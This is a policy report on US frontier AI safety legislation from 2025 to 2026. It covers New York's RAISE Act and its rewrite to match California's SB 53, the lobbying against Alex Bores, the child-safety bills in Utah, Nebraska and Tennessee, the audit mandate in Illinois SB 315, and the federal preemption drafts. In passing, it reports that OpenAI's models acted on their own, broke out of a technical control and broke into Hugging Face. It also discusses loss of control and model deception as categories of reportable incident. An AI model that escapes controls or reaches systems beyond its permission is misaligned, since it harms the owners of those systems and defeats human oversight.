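- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk.

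The strongest provision was a single sentence barring a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, so the ban would also have applied to a dangerous model that a company kept for its own business. The definition made exceptions for training, testing and complying with the law.

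Developers would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. A model acting on its own, the theft of its weights or the critical failure of a technical control would have counted as an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. The Attorney General could have sought the fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and asked a court to order a developer to stop.

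Critics focused on the word "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* argued that it gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General read "reasonable", but said this was an issue with many laws. A developer would have had little precedent to go by when deciding whether it could release a model. But a precise list of forbidden risks would have needed constant updating, and the bill created no body to do that.

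### Six months of lobbying and ten days of negotiation

The bill did not formally reach Hochul until December, which gave its opponents half a year to campaign against it. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York. Transformer found that the group had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills, including Google ads that appeared more than six million times.

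When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, Bores and Gounardes used it to argue for their own bill. Their statement, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), stressed how much the two measures had in common. The comparison made the RAISE Act look less radical, but it also raised the question of why New York needed different wording.

On December 9, Hochul sent the legislature a marked-up bill that replaced the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The two sides had ten days, not counting Sunday, to agree on a chapter amendment. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* quotes an anonymous source who described the offer as "take it or leave it."

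AI companies and startups had been asking for this kind of match. But according to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's offer went further than Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had requested. The sources recalled the group telling lawmakers that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

Campaign money is one possible explanation for why Hochul chose California's text. David Dayen, executive editor of the magazine *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had also lobbied against SB 1047, had recently held fundraisers for her. But Bores had held one too, which raised $250,000 for her. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. A source who had read the marked-up bill suggested to Lapowsky that a new attack ad against Bores had frightened the governor. None of this establishes her reason. Axios' *N.Y.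 Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that the public reason she gave when signing the bill was that it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators got her to restore some of what she had removed. They introduced the agreed changes on January 6, 2026, as Assembly Bill 9449 and Senate Bill 8828. The second house passed the amendment on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

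The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Going by the dates, the delay meant that New York had the stronger law for eight days.

### What the chapter amendment replaced

The table compares the June bill with the final text published by the New York State Senate and shows where each part of that text came from.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Source of the final rule |
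|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue and a frontier model | California |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million; some distilled models | Above 10^26 operations | California |
| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | California |
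| Dangerous models | Ban on deployment | No ban | California |
| Safety document | Must describe reasonable protections | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" risk | California, with New York's stronger wording |
| State access to unredacted document | On request | No stated right | California |
| Reportable incidents | Evidence of increased risk is enough | Most kinds require actual harm | California |
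| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | New York; California for the 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use | No regular reports | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | California, but New York must approve a different schedule |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | California's figure for a first violation; New York for repeats |
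| Regulator | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Attorney General and a new office | New York |
| Registration and fees | None | Required for large frontier developers | New York |
| Power to write rules | None | New office may add reporting duties | New York |

The most important loss in the rewrite was the ban on deploying dangerous models. Under the final law, a company whose tests reveal a serious danger may still release the model if its own framework allows it. The change in coverage also matters, because a startup that has spent billions of dollars on training but has little revenue has only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report with each model and reporting incidents. The law's fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers.

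New York's amendment copied California's definition of an incident, including a weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed four months after Hochul signed it. Like California's definition, New York's final one would probably not have required a report of the breach. The June version might well have required one, since OpenAI's models had acted on their own and broken out of a technical control, but the state would still have had to show that the breach was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

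The June bill already had a clause, nearly identical to the one in the signed law, that let developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025), two lawyers at Bond, Schoeneck & King, mistakenly describe this clause as a change Hochul made to soften liability.

### What stayed New York's own

The best-known provision to survive the rewrite is the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Under the final law, the 72 hours also start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its internal investigation unfinished.

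The authors also won two small changes to the wording of the safety framework. Hochul's text would have required developers to describe how they "approach" various risks. The final law requires them to describe in detail how they "handle" those risks. A company might have satisfied Hochul's wording with a page of general principles, but the final wording gives the Attorney General some basis for calling a vague document a violation.

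A new office within the Department of Financial Services will run the law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) identifies it as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement names the company's offices, contacts and main owners. A private company's main owners are those who hold 5 percent or more, or held that much in the previous five years.

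This is registration, not licensing, because the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement. The penalty for failing to file is also small. At $1,000 a day, a company would owe $365,000 after a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. But the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should show who is covered, while outside observers in California have had to guess. The filers will also share the office's costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than California's agencies do.

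The office's power to write rules could matter more than any of this. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including what happened after an incident and copies of their frameworks. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53. New York could perhaps use its power to learn about events like the Hugging Face breach. It probably could not restore the ban on dangerous models, since the law describes the additional requirements as requirements for information.

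Bores told Route Fifty that the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Berman and Oberfield thought it went no further in substance than California's. They are closer to the truth about the duties that apply from the first day, but Bores and Gounardes could still prove right if the office gets enough expert staff and uses its powers.

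### For and against a shared text

Technology lobbyists argued that companies need the same rules in every state. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final law as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" while Congress failed to act. A developer that already writes a framework for California can publish much the same one in New York, and its lawyers have only one definition of catastrophic risk to interpret.

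Supporters of regulation also had a reason to want New York's law to match California's. Opponents of state AI laws had warned that dozens of conflicting rules would force Congress to override them all. Phillips-Robins and Singer argue that the match weakens this warning, at least for frontier AI, and that companies that asked for the common text are unlikely to lobby hard to abolish it. They also suspect that Hochul thought California's version was less likely to provoke the industry.

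The main argument against copying SB 53 is that the copy adds little. Lapowsky compares the copying with the industry's earlier campaign to pass near-identical privacy laws across the country. Those laws at least gave each state's residents rights they would otherwise have lacked. SB 53 regulates developers, so a company that changes its conduct to comply in California has already made most of the changes New York would require. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

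Even the text Hochul first proposed would have let New York's Attorney General, as well as California's, enforce the same duties. In California, only Attorney General Rob Bonta can act on the complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework. From January 2027, New York's Attorney General could bring a case over similar conduct without waiting for him.

An anonymous source also raised a more serious objection with Lapowsky, that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. California's advocacy groups had accepted a weak bill as the best they could get in 2025. Within three months, the industry was citing that law as a reason to weaken a stronger bill in another state. A group that settles for a modest law in one state may therefore limit what its allies can win elsewhere, even though they had no part in the compromise.

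### The campaign against Bores

In 2025 Bores entered the race for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future, a super PAC, made him one of its targets. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and it had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Its first ad against Bores appeared in the week that Hochul sent back his bill, more than six months before the primary. According to Dayen, the ad said the RAISE Act would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe."

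Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Alex Bores through a subsidiary by mid-June 2026. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. In an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), Bores put the spending at $10 million and argued that the election result would show other politicians whether they could safely challenge the industry.

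Brown and colleagues found that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. Wimbish (2026) reported in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* that a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, raised $5 million and bought ads for him days before the vote.

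Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, was third with 10 percent.

The ads may account for Bores's four-point loss, but the result cannot show that they do. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg (D)* records that Nadler had endorsed Lasher in February. Most of the party's leadership supported Lasher too, and Bores's past work for Palantir was also a point of tension in the race. The attacks also brought Bores national attention and donors that a state legislator rarely has.

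The spending against Bores is better evidence of the political risk of writing such a bill than his defeat is. He faced more than $7 million in attacks over one state bill, even after the governor had replaced most of its text with wording the industry preferred. Bores had allies who could match that sum, but a legislator considering a similar bill in a smaller state cannot count on the same help.

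## Bills in other states and the Illinois law, 2025–2026

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of frontier AI bills each session among thousands of state AI bills. Michigan and Massachusetts lawmakers each introduced one for their 2025–2026 sessions. In early 2026, lawmakers in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois, mostly Republicans, introduced closely related bills that covered child safety as well as catastrophic risk. All of them stalled. Illinois then passed a different bill, SB 315, which copies most of the California and New York laws and adds the yearly outside audit that both states had dropped.

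Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, wrote Michigan's House Bill 4668, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it that July with SB 53 and the RAISE Act and found that all three had dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. Lightner's bill leaves incident reporting up to developers but requires outside audits, which makes it stricter on auditing than the laws later adopted by California and New York, both Democratic states.

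Massachusetts Senate Bill 2630, "Promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety", gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, as California's SB 53 does. The bill-tracking service LegiPlex lists both bills, along with New York's chapter amendment, as similar to Tennessee's bill. The list is weak evidence that one bill came from another, because software generates it and it also includes a New Mexico measure on a "Frontier Areas Task Force".

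No public account appears to name an outside drafter for either bill. CSIS treats both as part of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, but neither appears to have become law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, still described only three states with such laws.

### Bills that add child protection plans

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, introduced Utah's House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. His announcement, reproduced in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, describes "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups" and includes praise for the bill from the Secure AI Project and Encode, two of the three sponsors of SB 53. It also cites a survey in which 90 percent of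 Utah voters supported safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". Because the question combined the two aims, the result cannot show how many voters cared about catastrophic risk.

The January 28 text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), requires large frontier developers to produce a public safety plan, which California calls a frontier AI framework. Developers must also produce a child protection plan if they run a chatbot that has at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. This plan must cover the risk that the chatbot will treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. The developer must assess and reduce that risk, explain how it uses outside testers, and publish a summary before it puts a new model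 into the chatbot.

Utah's bill was stricter on catastrophic risk than California's law in several places. It required developers to report any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. California's legislature had cut the automatic duty to report stolen weights from SB 53 in September 2025. Two of SB 53's sponsors were now backing the Utah bill, which included that duty.

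Nebraska's Legislative Bill 1083 and Illinois's Senate Bill 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, share much of Utah's wording. All three bills define a chatbot in the same three parts and require the "inadvertent release" of model weights to be reported. SB 3261 also appears to retain wording from a bill like Utah's. Utah's bill covers only frontier developers, so it defines a child safety risk as one that comes from a frontier developer's own chatbot. SB 3261 repeats this definition although it also covers chatbot companies that have never trained a frontier model. Under a literal reading, those companies would have no child safety risks to assess. The bill's audit clause also refers to a "public safety plan", a term that Utah's bill defines but SB 3261 does not.

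Tennessee's House Bill 1898 has the same title as SB 3261, and the summary in LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) repeats the chatbot definition almost word for word.

| Bill | Authors | Who needs a child protection plan | Notable differences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia, Republican | Large frontier developers with a popular chatbot | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Stalled on the House floor |
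| Nebraska LB 1083 | Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn, Republicans | Chatbot companies with $25 million in revenue | Attorney General may update the definitions | Committee replaced the text; postponed indefinitely in April 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Jason Zachary and Ken Yager, Republicans | Chatbot companies with $25 million in revenue | Excludes chatbots for video games and customer service | Passed the House; died in April 2026 |
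| Illinois SB 3261 | Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | Chatbot companies with $25 million in revenue | Ban on dangerous models; yearly audits | Stalled in committee |

The bills more likely came from a shared template than from one state copying another, since legislators introduced them within weeks of each other. The most likely source is the Secure AI Project, which endorsed the Utah bill, testified for Nebraska's and presented Tennessee's to a state advisory council. However, no public record appears to name it as the drafter, and Fiefia's announcement also credits unnamed experts and child safety groups.

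### The White House letter to Utah

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 unanimously, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt endorsed it, according to News From The States. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which it said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The only reason given in the memo is that the bill conflicts with the administration's AI agenda.

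Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that the officials proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable. President Donald Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in late 2025. It named only Colorado, so many people had expected the administration to target Democratic states first.

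Supporters responded in public. The Child First Policy Center paid for digital billboards in Salt Lake City aimed at David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said that regulation should be left to the states. The House still set the bill aside without a vote, and UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported in March that it had not advanced since. The timing makes White House opposition the most likely reason the bill stalled. A separate Utah bill on companion chatbots, which simulate relationships, kept advancing after the memo.

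### Nebraska and Tennessee

The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) lists eight speakers in favour of Nebraska's bill at its hearing and none against. The supporters included the Secure AI Project, a representative of the state's Attorney General, a parents' group and two religious organisations. The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with language from another senator's bill. The new text would make chatbot companies put their users' wellbeing ahead of profit and would keep minors away from humanlike features. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that the legislature indefinitely postponed this version on April 17.

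The Tennessee bill got further. In April, Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, told the state's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the drafters had incorporated the feedback. He argued that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for state laws that protect children. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reported that amendments had limited the bill to companies above certain revenue and user thresholds, exempted academic research and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk.

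It is unclear which of these changes came from Washington. The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), introduced in January, already had the same revenue thresholds of $500 million and $25 million, the same threshold of a million users and an exemption for academic research. Some of the amendments may simply have made Tennessee's bill consistent with the others. Doris also wanted the bill to pass and had reason to stress the White House's involvement. If his account is right, the administration helped edit a bill in Tennessee two months after refusing to discuss changes to a similar one in Utah.

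The review did not end industry opposition to the bill. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications companies, wrote to the legislature on April 10 to oppose it. The trade group NetChoice argued that the safety plans, risk disclosures and quarterly reports plainly regulated AI development, which the White House's policy framework said states should not do. That was a fair reading of the half of the bill about frontier AI, regardless of any exceptions that covered the half about children.

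The Tennessee House passed HB 1898 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), which lists 15 Republicans and one Democrat as sponsors. The Senate sent its version back to a committee, and BillTrack50 marks the bill as dead on April 24.

Adding child safety gave Republican legislators a popular reason to support these bills and a possible answer to federal objections. It also made the catastrophic-risk rules easy to drop. Nebraska's committee kept only the subject of chatbots. In Utah, the chatbot bill advanced while the combined bill stalled.

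### Three competing proposals in Illinois

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, had two frontier AI bills in February 2026, SB 3261 and *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The second followed California's law closely, including in its proposal for a public computing cluster, called ILCompute.

SB 3261 was the strictest of the bills that resembled Utah's. Like New York's June 2025 bill, it would have barred a large frontier developer from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also have required a developer's plan to be good enough to prevent such a risk if carried out, which California's law does not require. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model injured a child or caused severe distress, but the bill's text is narrower. It would have let the Attorney General seek penalties for violations of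 the act and would not have given injured families a right to sue.

OpenAI supported a third proposal, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for mass-casualty harm, according to PPC Land. To qualify, a company would have needed to publish a safety plan, but experts told Fortune that this requirement was a very low bar and that the bill was unlikely to pass. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill in April and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements".

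SB 315, the bill that did pass, began in January 2025 as a change to the state's law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Reusing an old bill saves time late in a session because the bill has already completed some of the required steps. She filed a second full replacement on May 19, and the Senate passed the bill two days later by 52 votes to 5.

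The public therefore had very little time to see the final wording, although the Illinois Senate Democrats said the larger package of AI bills it belonged to followed months of hearings. The House approved the bill 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker announced the same day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he did so on July 6.

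Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, names Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, among the advocates who helped shape the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and OpenAI later wrote that it had talked with policymakers while the bill was being developed. As with SB 53, no public account appears to show who wrote which clause.

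### What the Illinois law requires

Most of SB 315 comes from earlier laws in California and New York. The table compares the bill with those two laws, using its engrossed text (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Subject | Illinois rule | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
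| Companies and models covered | More than $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties; models above 10^26 operations | California and New York |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | California and New York |
| Frontier AI framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" risk | California |
| Reportable incidents | Most kinds require actual harm | California and New York |
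| Reporting deadline | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | New York |
| Maximum fines | $1 million, then $3 million | New York |
| Ownership statement | Filed with the state and renewed every year | New York, which asks for one every two years |
| Local rules | Preempted | California |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | Neither |

Illinois sometimes chose the less strict version. For the framework, it returned to California's verb, which is looser than New York's "handle." It also kept California's narrow list of incidents, although bills in Utah and Nebraska had a broader one. Pritzker signed the law three days before OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face. If the law had been in force, it probably would not have required a report of the breach either.

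In a smaller addition, Illinois calls for the risk summaries that large developers publish with each new model to be machine-readable, so that researchers can compare claims across companies without copying them out of long documents.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when developers must start to report incidents and publish a report with each new model. A year later, they must also publish a framework and hire an auditor. The framework delay has little practical effect because California already requires the same companies to publish one. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The agency's first public report is due in January 2029.

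### The yearly audit

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and publication, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

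Developers must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the parts they redacted from public documents. They may require the auditor to read sensitive material on their premises and take no notes. In the final report, the auditor describes any significant departures from the rules and the developer's reasons for them, assesses the developer's internal controls, and explains the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

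Under SB 315, state officials also receive the redacted copy of the report, so they may never learn of a problem the auditor found if the company can justify redacting it. SB 3261 would have let the Attorney General inspect the full report and would have required the auditor to say whether the redactions were reasonable.

TechNet complained that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. Wisor thought the audit covered too little. He told Dougherty that a company could write a poor framework, follow it exactly and pass, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor's description fits the text better, because the auditor judges compliance, not whether a model is safe. But TechNet had a point about vague frameworks, since an auditor has to guess what would break a company's promise if it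 promises only "appropriate" safeguards. SB 3261 asked auditors to list any parts of a plan that were too unclear to check, but SB 315 has no similar requirement.

Like California and New York, Illinois lets companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

### Why the audit survived

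MultiState says OpenAI's "sudden change of heart" helped, as did a start date that gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. The date cannot explain much, because California legislators cut their version even though it would not have started until 2030.

Company support probably mattered more. California's legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53 while narrowing the bill to satisfy opponents. In Illinois, two of the leading developers that would be audited supported the bill, so TechNet objected without their backing. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever".

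The dangers had also become easier to describe. Daniel Didech, the bill's Democratic sponsor in the House, cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too capable as a cyberweapon to release publicly. California legislators had no comparable examples in the summer of 2025. The audit requirement was also less demanding than it might have been, since companies choose the auditor, write the framework and redact the report.

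### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it had shown some support for state AI laws before it backed the Illinois bill. In April 2026, the month she testified for SB 3444, Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by passing "aligned frameworks". By late May, OpenAI had gone further and accepted a bill with mandatory audits and no liability shield. It may have found that choice easier because the experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

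In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued for what he calls "reverse federalism" (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that a single national law would be best, but that until Congress passes one, states can create a national standard in practice by enacting laws that mirror each other. Congress could then adopt what the states already agree on. Lehane named three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

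Lehane also wanted states to stop there. He warned that further provisions risked "policy creep" and a patchwork that would take money away from safety work, especially at small companies. The concern about small companies does not fit these laws well, because their heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. He also argued that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified information. This argument is stronger, since few state agencies could test whether a frontier model could help build a weapon. But following it would rule out most of what Wisor considered the next step, having outside evaluators judge whether a model is ready for release.

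### Better laws or a comfortable text

Each state arguably improved on the last. California wrote the basic rules, New York shortened the reporting deadline and added a registry, and Illinois adopted both and added the audit. The Illinois sponsors estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the country's AI market. That share understates the laws' reach, because a developer releases the same models everywhere. An auditor hired to satisfy the Illinois law will examine the framework a company uses nationwide, so the audit requirement can change practice in every state.

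The more sceptical reading is that the largest companies found a text they could accept and encouraged states to copy it. Lehane's account of New York fits this reading. He credited the state with showing that California's approach "could be adopted across jurisdictions" and did not mention the stronger bill that Hochul had rewritten. The stricter alternatives in Illinois also fared badly. SB 3261, which would have banned dangerous models, stalled, while the bill that OpenAI and Anthropic supported passed almost unanimously.

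Two think tanks that usually favour free markets disagree about whether the copying is welcome. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* calls the spreading rules "misguided mandates" and counts New York's decision to follow California among them. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the elements the three laws share. Lehane's list is similar but also includes an audit.

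The audit requirement is the best evidence against the purely sceptical reading, because it shows that company support did not hold the Illinois text to California's level. The California and New York laws had no such requirement. Illinois added it over a trade group's objections, and within weeks OpenAI was describing it as essential. But the companies accepted a rule that makes them prove they kept their promises, which burdens them less than one that could stop a release. No state has had a ban on deploying dangerous models since New York's chapter amendment.

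## State text in federal drafts and the dispute over preemption, 2025–2026

The first serious attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, attached to the 2025 budget bill, on enforcing most state laws that limited or regulated AI. It would not have put federal rules in their place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the moratorium spared laws "facilitating" AI. Its supporters shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

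President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal law overriding them. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, which would still let states protect children but not regulate AI development. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress, and the 99 to 1 vote suggested that Congress would want something in return for blocking the states. The next proposal paired preemption with federal rules, most of them taken from the state laws it would override.

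### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft, which members of Congress publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Two more members from each party supported it. The first part of the 269-page draft was a federal version of the state frontier AI laws. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

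The draft adopted the states' requirements for frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports, their thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, and California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents.

Even the draft's lighter duties would have applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, a minimum that state laws don't have. A startup without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would have had no duties under the draft, though state law requires it to publish a basic report if it releases a frontier model.

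The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was much broader than the states'. It covered unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", whether or not anyone was hurt. Read literally, the last phrase could include every time a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring a safeguard, so a federal office might have received thousands of trivial reports. But the draft left out a model deceiving its developer, which all three states include.

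Federal penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. This rule is harsher than state law for a company that ignores a deadline. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, whereas a California court that treated the delay as one violation could impose at most $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal penalties might still be weaker, since New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations and no state clearly limits a continuing violation to one penalty a day. That would matter only if a court found several violations in a single day.

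The timing was a bigger weakness. The ban on state laws would have started at once, but large developers would have had a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For up to a year, states could not have enforced their own rules on frameworks and no federal rule would have replaced them. The ban and both duties would have expired three years after the act became law.

### The FRONTIER Act

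Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a shorter bill on July 23, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. It sorts developers into three groups, with duties that add up:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. They must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
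- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the government.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A licensed auditor must also assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

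The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that state laws regulate lightly. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework and a yearly audit under the act, but not under any state law.

| Subject | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
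| Theft of weights or loss of control | Reportable if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable | Always reportable |
| Deception by a model | Reportable if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Not listed | Same as the states |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million a day | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
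| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance every year; adequacy at least every six months for the largest companies |
| State laws blocked | None | Those on model development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

Between June and July the federal text moved closer to the newest state laws. The 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement that large developers must file both match New York's rules, although the federal penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including by letting a company require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes.

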